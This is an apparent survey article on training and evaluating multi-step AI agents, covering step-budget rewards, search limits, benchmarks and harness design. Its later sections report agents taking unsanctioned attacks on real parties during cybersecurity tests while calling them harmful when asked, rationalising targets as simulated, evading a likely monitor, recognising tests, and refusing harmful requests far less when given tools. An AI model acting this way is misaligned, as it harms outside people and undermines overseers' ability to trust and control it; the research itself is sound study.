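- Trunc stops the run at the budget and rewards it only if the task is done by then.
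- Gate lets the run continue, but gives it nothing if it overspends.
- Gate-Neg also lets it continue, and gives −1 for any overspending.
- Dual subtracts one penalty for overspending at all and another that grows with the amount.

In full, the Dual reward is

R − ½ · clip(C/b − 1, 0, 1) − Λ_b · 1[C > b]

where clip keeps the middle term's value between 0 and 1, and 1[C > b] is 1 if the run overspent and 0 otherwise. Λ_b is a price for overspending that the training program learns separately for each budget. It starts at zero, rises when more than 5% of runs at that budget overspend, and can't go above 0.5.

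The table gives the rewards for four possible runs with a budget of 10 steps and Λ_b at its maximum. The last column is the average gap, in percentage points of within-budget success, between each reward and the best reward at the same budget. The average covers both model sizes, both environments and every kind of budget.

| Reward | Succeeds in 8 steps | Fails in 8 | Succeeds in 15 | Fails in 15 | Average gap to best |
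|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 1 | 0 | 0 (stopped at 10) | 0 (stopped at 10) | 7.56 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Dual | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.92 |

Trunc and Gate give identical rewards, but Gate came much closer to the best result. They differ in the text that the model learns from. With Gate, a run that exceeds the limit includes everything the model did after step 10. If another run on the same task succeeded within the limit, the longer run has a negative advantage, and training makes those late actions less likely. With Trunc, the harness ends the run at the limit, so the model gets no training on what it would have done afterwards. The harness also guarantees perfect compliance during training, so that compliance doesn't show that the model has learned to stop.

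Gate still discards some information, because it gives a late success the same score as a failure. Early in training, all eight runs in a group may exceed a tight budget. Gate then scores them all zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dual can still score a late success above a failure, and a small overrun above a large one. This may be why Dual had the smallest average gap, though its lead over the much simpler Gate was only 0.4 points.

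Agents trained with the Gate-Neg reward generally complied best with the step limit, but they solved fewer tasks. Gate-Neg gives a lower score for solving a task one step late than for giving up, and Lamb and colleagues suspect that this makes agents hesitant near the limit. They report that the developers of Kimi K3, a large open model, also used a reward that changes abruptly at a threshold. The developers trained a separate expert model for each level of effort and then distilled the experts.

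Letting runs exceed their budget uses computing time that Trunc saves. The ranking is also uncertain because most of the comparisons use a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the training for another reward with different random seeds, within-budget success varied by around ten points at intermediate budgets. Gate leads Trunc by about four points, though that is an average over eight settings. None of the rewards made agents stay within budget every time, so a user with a strict budget still needs a harness that enforces it.

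### Forcing an answer at the limit

In *AdaTurn*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) included forced answers at the turn limit in training. Their agents examine detailed images by zooming in on one region after another. An agent with too few turns may still be zooming in when the harness stops it, and so never answer.

According to Liang and colleagues, earlier training methods mishandled runs that exceeded the step limit. *DeepEyes*, which describes an image agent, counted them as wrong, which discourages long searches. *Mini-o3*, which describes another, left them out of training, so the model learned nothing about what to do at the limit. *VSearcher* (2026), which describes a search agent with up to 30 tool calls, counts these runs towards the group's average score but not towards the loss. If these runs score zero, the group's successes stand further above the average, but training doesn't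 discourage the actions in the runs that went over.

In AdaTurn, the prompt states the maximum number of turns. If the model asks for a tool on its last turn, the harness does the following:

1. It discards the request and returns to the point just before it.
2. It adds a message saying that the tool budget has run out and the model must give its best answer.
3. It scores that answer for accuracy like any other.
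4. It trains the model on the whole run, including the search that led up to the answer.

The limit varied from 4 to 12 turns during training. These are the accuracies in per cent on VisualProbe, a set of questions about small details in large images:

| Difficulty | Mini-o3, 4 turns | AdaTurn, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns | AdaTurn, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 26.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 | 48.1 |
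| Medium | 36.7 | 47.6 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Easy | 42.4 | 61.2 | 67.0 | 66.7 |

AdaTurn gained 11 to 19 points of accuracy with a four-turn limit and lost almost none with a 32-turn limit, which is well beyond the longest limit used in training. The pattern was the same with a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whose accuracy on the hard questions with a four-turn limit rose from 24.9% to 45.9%.

Some of this gain probably comes from the harness. AdaTurn also requires an answer at the limit during testing, while a Mini-o3 run that reaches the limit can end without one. Some forced answers would be correct even without new training. Training can make forced answers more accurate, and less common if the agent learns to answer sooner. Testing Mini-o3 with the same final message requiring an answer would show how much the training contributes.

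The other experiments suggest that the training affects more than the last turn. Liang and colleagues got worse results when they trained only on the forced answers, or left the earlier turns out of the loss, than when they trained on whole runs. A model with a four-turn limit needs to choose its close-ups differently from the start.

### Search agents with longer limits

Most experiments that vary the training limit use far fewer steps than agents may need to search the web for difficult facts. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), raising the limit from 4 to 6 turns made almost no difference to accuracy on NQ, a question-answering dataset. A small reward term based on the number of searches mattered more. Without it, the agent used turns excessively or erratically, and training was less stable.

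In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with a default limit of 4 tool-call turns. After training, agents built on Qwen3-8B averaged between 1.6 and 3.0 searches, depending on the reward, so questions of this kind may not need a much higher limit. The standard Wikipedia collection lacked the evidence for more than a third of the training questions. Adding the missing documents improved scores by 2 to 6 points, which was more than the differences between training methods.

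A fixed limit doesn't always shorten an agent's runs. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text search agents with a limit of six steps. Before training, runs averaged 2.27 steps and 32% stopped after one. After training, they averaged 4.28 steps and 32% used all six. The training questions chain together up to four facts, so an agent that stops after one search rarely gets the reward. Shen and colleagues' web agent had a higher fixed limit of 10 steps, but its runs became shorter. The number of steps an agent learns to take therefore depends on the tasks as well as the limit. Peng and colleagues did not train with any other limit, so it isn't clear whether six steps held their agents back.

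Some developers directly reward runs of a particular length. In *SearchArt* (2026), part of the reward depends on the share of the maximum number of turns that a run uses. This part rises over a range of short runs and then stays flat over a middle range, to discourage the agent from stopping too early or continuing too long. It ties the agent's behaviour to the limit more closely than a reward for success alone. If the maximum doubles, a 20-turn run uses half the share it did before and may earn less, although the question is no harder.

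In long searches, an agent can run out of context before it runs out of steps. *LexiHorizon* (2026) reports that 99.88% of runs produced a valid answer when agents were trained with a 128,000-token context budget, compared with 66.97% with 64,000 tokens. The smaller budget also weakened the learning signal, because so many runs ended before they could earn a reward. A step limit that cut off a third of training runs would create a similar problem.

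*Search More, Think Less* (2026) tests a search agent on BrowseComp with limits from 50 to 300 steps. As the limit rose, the median length of successful runs hardly changed, while most failed runs continued until they reached the limit. A higher limit still raised the success rate, because it gave the agent time to solve some of the hardest questions. But the experiment seems to vary the limit only in testing, after training. It therefore can't show whether training with a limit of 300 would cause the aimless exploration that Shen and colleagues saw with a limit of 30, or whether harder questions and better rewards would prevent it.

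## What multi-step evaluations show that single-turn tests miss

Unlike an agent, a model in a single-turn test never has to deal with the results of its answer. Some strengths and faults therefore appear only in a trajectory, and each needs its own measurement:

| What a trajectory can show | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the next call from the last result | Tasks completed when later calls depend on earlier results |
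| Carrying state | Accuracy on later requests compared with the first |
| Recovering | Share of errors that the agent later repairs |
| Stopping | Share of final reports that match the true state of the environment |
| Side effects | Changes to the environment that nobody requested |
| Consistency | Share of tasks the agent completes in every one of several runs |

Duan and colleagues measure recovery by counting repaired errors, Chen and colleagues use household tasks to measure stopping, and the final questions in EpiBench's episodes measure how well an agent carries state.

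### State, side effects and consistency

In benchmarks that simulate a conversation, a "turn" is usually one user message and everything the agent does in response, which can take many steps. *ToolTurns* (2026) covers nine models in simulated conversations, each with a first request and two follow-ups. All nine scored highest on the first request, though this may be because the follow-ups were harder.

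*TurnWise* (2026) avoids this problem in conversations without tools by comparing a model's reply within a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversational reply wins less than half the time, the conversation has made the model worse.

Even multi-step evaluations can easily miss side effects. The multi-turn checker in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, examines only the final state of a simulated service. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) points out that unnecessary calls therefore don't lower an agent's score. An agent that asks before deleting something or making a payment fails the turn because the simulated user never answers. In the basic category, the reference solution takes a destructive action without asking in 322 of 734 turns.

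*CAREFUL-Bench* ran each of the leaderboard's 128 functions in the simulator and compared the state before and after to find out what the function does. Two people and two language models then judged which changes were destructive. With these labels, a program can count unrequested destructive calls, duplicate changes and surplus steps in recorded runs. Adding hints about the effects to the function descriptions made no measurable difference to any of eight models. Adding a user who answers questions raised scores by up to four points for the models that ask, and had no effect on the rest.

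Agents with the same success rate can differ in efficiency. In *RideWay* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 without thinking both succeeded 88.1% of the time, but their efficiency scores on successful runs differed by 11 points. Some models with high success rates had too many exchanges with the user, while others made too many tool calls.

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Suppose one agent always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks, and another has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both average 50%. But if each agent attempts every task four times, the first solves 50 tasks on all four attempts, while the second solves only about six that consistently. A user who needs a task done reliably would want the first agent, at least for the tasks it can do.

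### Correct calls and failed tasks

Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, show how far a model can be from finishing a task when many of its individual choices are right. They started with plain-language questions about 11 databases, each with a database query that answers it, and converted the queries into tool calls that give the same answer. They did this in three ways:

| Dataset | Tools available | Calls needed | Kind of tool |
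|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT-BIRD | 7 | 2.7 on average | General tools such as filter and sort, with the details in the arguments |
| SEL-BIRD | About 49 | 2.9 on average | Narrower tools, such as one that retrieves a particular column |
| REST-BIRD | About 125 | 1 | Dedicated tools that each answer a whole question |

One SLOT-BIRD question about schools takes three calls. The model has to filter for magnet schools, filter the result by a numerical threshold, and retrieve the column that contains the answer.

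In the main test, models wrote the whole sequence in one response. Each call gives its output a label that later calls can use, so a model can chain calls together without seeing any results. Elder and colleagues scored the choice of functions, including their positions in the sequence, and then the arguments of the correctly chosen functions. They also ran the calls to see whether they produced the right answer. These are some of the results on SLOT-BIRD, where the first two scores combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

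| Model | Choice of functions | Arguments | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 6% |
| GPT-4o, tools described in the prompt | 0.20 | 0.71 | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 2% |
| Granite 8B | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3 had the highest completion rate of any model on this dataset, at only 7%. GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks than Mixtral, although it scored far lower on choosing functions.

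Much of the gap arises because a task needs every part to be right. DeepSeek-V3 made 54% of the necessary calls and got 67% of the arguments right in those calls. The average task has 2.7 calls and about 3.3 arguments. If errors were independent, as in the pⁿ model, the completion rate would be roughly

0.54^2.7 × 0.67^3.3 ≈ 0.05

or 5%, not far from the actual figure. Formatting was also a problem. Most failures on SLOT-BIRD involved output without the structure needed to link the calls, so a failed task does not always mean that the model misunderstood the question.

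The 7% shows that partial scores can hide failure on the whole task. But all of these scores come from single responses, so they don't measure what happens when a model can see the results of its calls.

### What a ten-step loop changed

Elder and colleagues therefore ran four of the models as ReAct agents with a limit of ten steps. These are the percentages of tasks completed, first with one response and then with the loop:

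| Model | SLOT-BIRD | SEL-BIRD | REST-BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 2 → 8 | 4 → 5 | 24 → 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 → 6 | 0 → 8 | 42 → 42 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 → 14 | 16 → 17 | 47 → 49 |
| GPT-4o | 3 → 15 | 9 → 12 | 38 → 50 |

The loop raised completion by an average of 8 points on SLOT-BIRD, 3 on SEL-BIRD and 5.5 on REST-BIRD. The gain on REST-BIRD is a little surprising, since each question needs only one call. For GPT-4o, part of the gain may come from correcting its tendency, when it had a single response, to answer the question itself instead of choosing a function.

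The trajectories also show how the agents failed. On REST-BIRD, none of the four agents ran out of steps, and they got stuck repeating a step in at most 5% of runs. On SLOT-BIRD, they got stuck in 32% to 60% of runs and ran out of steps in 5% to 27%. On SEL-BIRD, they got stuck in 24% to 58% and ran out in 17% to 66%. A run can count as both. The average task on these datasets needs about three calls, well under the limit of ten, so many of the agents that ran out of steps were probably not making progress. Elder and colleagues did not test a higher limit.

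One experiment tested how much the agents relied on tool names by replacing every name with a meaningless one such as "func_12". Completion fell only slightly on REST-BIRD, where each tool has a detailed description, but fell to nearly zero on the other two datasets. An agent could in principle try an unfamiliar tool and work out its purpose from the output, but these agents apparently could not do this well enough to finish within ten steps.

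The models also ranked differently in a loop than with a single response. On REST-BIRD, GPT-4o came third of the four with one response and first as an agent. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the completion rates are outdated. The method is still useful because it tests the same model on the same questions with and without feedback.

### Whether single-turn scores predict multi-step scores

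*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters scored 84.92% on single-turn function calling and 56.25% on multi-turn tasks. A gap this large does not by itself make multi-turn scores unpredictable, because if every model lost the same 29 points, the single-turn test would still rank them correctly. The single-turn test would be less useful if the models' scores on it were close together, as they are on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark in the same paper. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 80% on ACEBench's single-turn tasks, GPT-4o 78% and GPT-4o mini 76%, and the differences were larger on its multi-turn tasks.

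Correlations give a better idea of what one score reveals about another. *MCPEval* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.85 between choosing the right tool and filling in its parameters, and concludes that tool use is a single, unified ability. But these are two parts of the same call. *TerraBench* (2026), in which agents answer numerical questions from data about the Earth, compares scores for tool use with the accuracy of the final answer:

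| Tool-use score | Correlation with the final answer |
|---|---|
| Choosing the right tools | 0.36 |
| Calling them in the right order | 0.36 |
| Choosing the right categories of tool | 0.33 |
| Filling in the arguments | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the answers, so an agent can follow most of the right procedure and still get the number wrong. The published SLOT-BIRD scores give a correlation of about 0.55 between choosing functions and completing tasks across the eleven model configurations, which falls between the two papers' results. Every completion rate is so low, though, that a few tasks could change the correlation noticeably.

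*UserSWE* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison and uses much newer models. It tests coding agents in conversations where a simulated user keeps responding, and also runs the four leading agents on 42 single-turn tasks from two existing benchmarks. In a single-turn task the user makes only one request, but the agent can still take many steps, so the comparison tests the effect of a continuing conversation rather than of a loop.

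Claude Fable 5.1 led by a wide margin on the single-turn tasks and also solved the most tasks in the first turn of the conversations. GPT-6 Astra was last of the four for the first three turns but led by the eighth. The four agents finished close together, having solved between 76.4% and 81.9% of the tasks, and one task in a set of 42 is worth 2.4 points, so these results are better evidence that the order can change than for any particular order. Someone who expects to give an agent a single instruction would choose differently from someone who expects to work with it for a long session.

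### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Single-turn tests also measure refusal, typically by asking a model for help with something harmful and checking whether it declines. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse when they have tools that could carry out the request.

They used the harmful requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with suitable tools, and changed the setting in stages. Models first answered in ordinary chat. They then received instructions for an agent, but no tools. In the next condition, the tools were visible, but the prompt told the model to answer in words. In the last, the prompt told it to act. These are the percentages of requests that each model refused:

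| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
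| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

Every model refused less often when it had to act, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Giving models agent instructions without tools made little difference. Refusal rates in chat were a poor predictor of refusal rates as agents. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused about equally often in chat, but when told to act, one refused 10% of requests and the other 78%.

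A language model judged the text in the table's first two conditions, and a program looked for calls to the relevant tools in the last two. This change in scoring could explain some of the drop when tools become visible, but not the drop of 3 to 44 points between the last two columns, which were scored the same way.

Rodríguez and colleagues could also detect from a model's internal activity that a request was harmful, whether or not the model had tools. But with tools, the signal had to be much stronger before the model refused. They tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters and switched off reasoning where possible, so the size of the gap may differ in current commercial agents.

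### What a model does and what it calls harmful

During cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, agents running some of the strongest recent models took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project to complete its assigned challenge. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, and in October it published an analysis of why the model acted as it did.

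The details are in a longer report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to a point in the run just before the attack and took the summary that the model relied on to continue its work. They edited this summary to add varying amounts of evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. From there, they did one of two things:

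- They let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results so that nothing reached the internet.
- They asked it directly about the target and about whether an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

As the evidence increased, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack as often as before. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model stopped in most runs but went ahead in 3 of 25.

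This is unusually clean evidence for the value of testing a whole task, because the question and the task started from the same information. Testing only the questions would have made the model look much better. The agent that walked into walls in Okcu and colleagues' grid world showed a harmless version of the same gap.

Mythos 5 was not the only model to behave this way. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the target was a real person, three models showed a clear gap.

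The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long and difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this because they lacked information about how the developers had trained the models. Biased reasoning may also be part of the explanation. Mythos 5 often concluded from weak evidence that its target was simulated. One example of this evidence was a project file that only showed that the project's owner used AI coding tools. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported this conclusion, which allowed the task to continue.

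The investigation covers only cybersecurity tasks, and models varied widely. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs, while two of the other seven models never did.

### A single question in a loop

Despite these results, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides strong evidence that putting a model in an agent loop does not make every model less safe. Gringras registered his plan in advance and collected 60,112 scored responses from six leading models, using benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of harness.

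| Change | Effect on measured safety |
|---|---|
| ReAct instead of a direct answer | −0.8 points |
| Several agents instead of a direct answer | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce instead of a direct answer | −7.3 points |
| Open-ended instead of multiple-choice, bias questions | +4.8 points |
| Open-ended instead of multiple-choice, sycophancy questions | +19.6 points |

The ReAct effect was statistically significant but within two points, and Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences that small as equivalent to no effect. Changing the question format had a much larger effect, generally between 5 and 20 points. He attributes the format effect to measurement rather than a change in the model's underlying safety, partly because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

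Format also largely explains the map-reduce result. In this design, one model call splits up the question, several workers answer the parts, and a final call combines their answers. The split usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the workers treated the question as open-ended and the final call had to turn their answers back into a choice.

Average effects hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras therefore recommends testing each combination of model and harness. He also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval around that estimate, from 0 to 0.88, is too wide to support decisions about releasing a model.

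This study is more consistent with the evidence on agents than it first appears. Its benchmark items are self-contained questions, so answering one doesn't affect what the model faces later. Putting such a question in a ReAct loop gives the model more opportunity to reason, but it does not create a multi-step task. No intermediate results determine the right next action, and the model has no unfinished goal that a harmful shortcut would help it reach. The small ReAct effect also matches the second column of Rodríguez and colleagues' table, where agent instructions without tools had little effect on refusals. The loop alone therefore seems to matter little, but these results don't show how a model behaves when it has tools and a hard task to finish.

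The same distinction applies to capability. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout on the records of 100 simulated patients under three conditions. In the first, the model received the relevant records and responded once. In the second, it received the same records but worked with 13 tools and could take up to 40 actions. In the third, it started with only a patient identifier and had to find the records itself.

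When the records were already in the prompt, the agent loop lowered scores for all three models on every task except diagnosis. Scores fell by 0.07 to 0.19 on summarising and retrieving information. Some of this drop may be due to runs that produced no readable answer within the limit, which scored zero. Diagnosis was different because it required evidence from many parts of a patient's history. Agents that searched for this evidence themselves scored 0.14 to 0.34 higher than the same models did with a single response.

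One way to check whether a task is multi-step is to ask whether the model could list all of its actions before seeing any results. It could for a bias question, where the only action is the answer, but not for the Orvane Bridge question, where each search depends on the results of the previous one.

### The costs of multi-step tests

Multi-step results are noisy because a small difference early in a run can change the rest of it. *RideWay* ranks 24 models, but the uncertainty ranges of models ranked next to each other overlap, so the ranking shows broad groups rather than an exact order. In MCP-SafetyBench, a difference of three tasks made a longer step limit look harmful.

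Noise makes rare behaviour especially easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If every run had that same chance of going wrong, a single run would show no unsanctioned actions 79% of the time, and five runs would show none 31% of the time.

Running more tests and reading the results both cost money. After the July incident, AISI reviewed 122 runs containing more than 212,000 messages, an average of more than 1,700 per run, The Record reported in August 2026. Language models can do some of the reading, but they can miss things. Järviniemi and colleagues say that an Anthropic monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at the company, because the model's own reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

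The cause of a failure can also be hard to identify. A wrong answer at step eight may come from a bad search at step two, a tool that returned misleading data, or a harness that misparsed the model's output. On REST-BIRD, between 48% and 65% of the ReAct runs ended in errors that Elder and colleagues left unclassified. Sometimes the test itself causes the failure, as with the simulated user who never answers an agent that asks for permission.

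Grading the quality of a trajectory can help locate a mistake, but it can also reward agents that only look competent. *ToolTurns* describes a conversation in which GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 on a quality rubric but failed all three of the user's requests. An agent that makes a few sensible calls and writes a fluent answer can score well on such a rubric even if the answer is wrong.

The most awkward drawback is that models may recognise a test, which can distort the results. An agent that thinks its environment is simulated may do things it would not do in a real one, while an agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. A simulated environment also has to stay convincing over many steps, while the agent is able to investigate it. In one of AISI's simulations, Claude Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's security certificate was mathematically valid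 to find out whether its tool results were invented.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replay of the incident because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs while it worked, but it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models attacked much less often and were also much more likely to suspect this kind of test. The researchers could not determine whether the lower attack rate reflected better conduct or better recognition of tests.

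## How results depend on the design of the loop

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. To separate their contributions, researchers run the same model in several harnesses, or change one part of a harness and keep the rest fixed.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, describes a harness as three procedures, C, U and T. Each step of the loop is

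cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

and the loop ends when T(sₜ) = 1. The state sₜ holds the history, files, plan and remaining budget. C builds the context from the state, and the model draws an action aₜ from its policy π. U then carries out the action and produces an observation and a new state, and T is the stopping rule. In Yao and colleagues' formula, the context was everything that had happened so far. Here it is only what C selects, so two harnesses can give a model different inputs after identical histories.

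### Tools

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a ReAct harness in which they could change one component at a time. They ran four open models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a limit of 300 steps. In one test, they compared a full set of tools for reading, editing and searching files with bash, a general command line, on its own. These are the success rates with the full set and then with bash only:

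| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | 28.1% → 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | 44.9% → 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | 37.1% → 43.8% |

The smallest model kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call, and its average run length fell from 71 turns to 15. The largest model combined several operations into one command, and its cost on SWE-bench fell by 53%.

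When Mistral had only bash instead of the full set of tools, its score fell 23 points on SWE-bench but rose 7 on Terminal-Bench. With the full set, it had used bash for 40% of its actions on SWE-bench and 72% on Terminal-Bench, so it relied less on the removed tools on Terminal-Bench. The full set also checks edited Python files for errors automatically, so the two setups differ in more than the number of tools.

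Fan and colleagues also removed a tool for writing and updating a plan. Without it, Nemotron-3 30B ended 69% of its SWE-bench runs before editing any file, up from 28%, and its success rate fell from 25.2% to 13.6%. For the two strongest models, the planning tool changed the success rate by at most 2 percentage points on SWE-bench but cut costs by about 30%, mainly because the models checked less after an edit.

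### Context trimming

If a harness never trims the history, a run has to end when the history fills the model's context window. The window then works like a step limit that gets lower as the tool results get longer.

Fan and colleagues compared no trimming with four ways of shortening or summarising old material. With a window of 32,000 tokens, 79% of SWE-bench runs overflowed when nothing was trimmed, and trimming raised success by an average of 36 points. With 128,000 tokens, 9% overflowed and the gain was under 3 points. Trimming made runs longer but barely changed the order in which agents searched, edited and tested. Some versions let the model retrieve material that the harness had removed, but in over half of those settings no model did so.

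Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness. The control kept the full conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted. The other configuration began shortening old tool results when the prompt reached half the window, but kept the newest four in full. It also intervened when the agent repeated a failing command or kept rereading files without making an edit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted 169 SWE-bench tasks in each configuration, with 480 seconds per attempt:

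| Context window | Solved by control | Solved with trimming and interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The added features recovered about half of what the control lost when it moved from the largest window to the smallest. Lewis did not test trimming and interventions separately, but the gap disappeared in the largest window. Since an agent can repeat itself in a window of any size, this suggests that trimming produced most of the improvement. With the smallest window, the same settings also helped three other models, and Devstral improved most, from 22 solutions to 53.

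### Keeping earlier reasoning

Some harnesses discard a model's reasoning after each call and keep only its actions and their results. This matters a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games with no stated rules or goal, because an agent has to work out the rules by experimenting and remember its conclusions.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping the reasoning between calls and turning on compaction, which summarises old context. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

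ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now reports results from two harnesses. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. The gap between them is large for OpenAI's recent models:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
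| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 was the first model with a perfect score, but only in the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026*. The better setup need not cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the GPT-6 runs cost $26,000 with the Standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter, perhaps because the adapter spared the model from working out the same things again.

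These comparisons change reasoning retention and compaction together, so they don't show the effect of either alone. They also seem to conflict with Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, in which removing earlier reasoning did little harm. The tasks may explain the difference. Mouseli and Moayedi's agent could always work out the state of its files from the recorded history, whereas an agent's theories about the rules of an unfamiliar game may exist only in its reasoning.

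ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison without provider-specific settings, while OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its setup. The Standard score is useful for comparing models with the same minimal memory, and the adapter score is closer to what a developer using OpenAI's own interface can expect. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score would be a mistake.

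### Retries and recovery

A harness can resend a request that timed out, pass a tool error back to the model, or ask the model to continue a response that hit the output limit. The best evidence is about cut-off responses and comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which tested Qwen3.8-27B on 447 SWE-bench tasks in three harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode.

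Claude Code prompted the model to continue after a cut-off, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at a cut-off, and 33 of those failed. Its pass rate was 8 to 9 points below those of the other two harnesses. The 34 runs make up 7.6% of the tasks, almost enough to explain the gap, though the other harnesses would have failed some of those tasks too.

To test the explanation, Liu and Han took the 73 tasks on which an OpenCode run had ended at the output limit. They ran each task twice with the original limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 of 146 runs with the original limit to 99 of 146 with the higher one (p = 0.076). The increase is in the expected direction but is not conclusive.

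Harnesses can also include rules meant to break repeated-action loops. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failures. They kept this rule fixed throughout, and Lewis tested a similar one only together with other changes, so neither experiment measures the effect of such a rule on its own.

### Checks before finishing

Before accepting an answer, a harness can make the agent check its work, as Shen and colleagues did with their re-check prompt. A harness can also run the whole task several times and have a second model choose the best run.

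*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a test of the second approach on Terminal-Bench 2. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each task five times in a harness called Terminus-Kira, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the results. This raised accuracy from 74.7% for a single run to 79.4%, but required five times as many runs. The gain comes from selection, since the agent can't use the verifier's output to correct its work.

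Built-in verification does not guarantee that an agent will reject bad work. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three open-source harnesses. Only OpenHands-SDK had explicit verification steps, and only it had runs that they labelled verification failures, meaning the agent had accepted a plausible but wrong solution. There were 14 of these in 100 runs.

### Stopping rules

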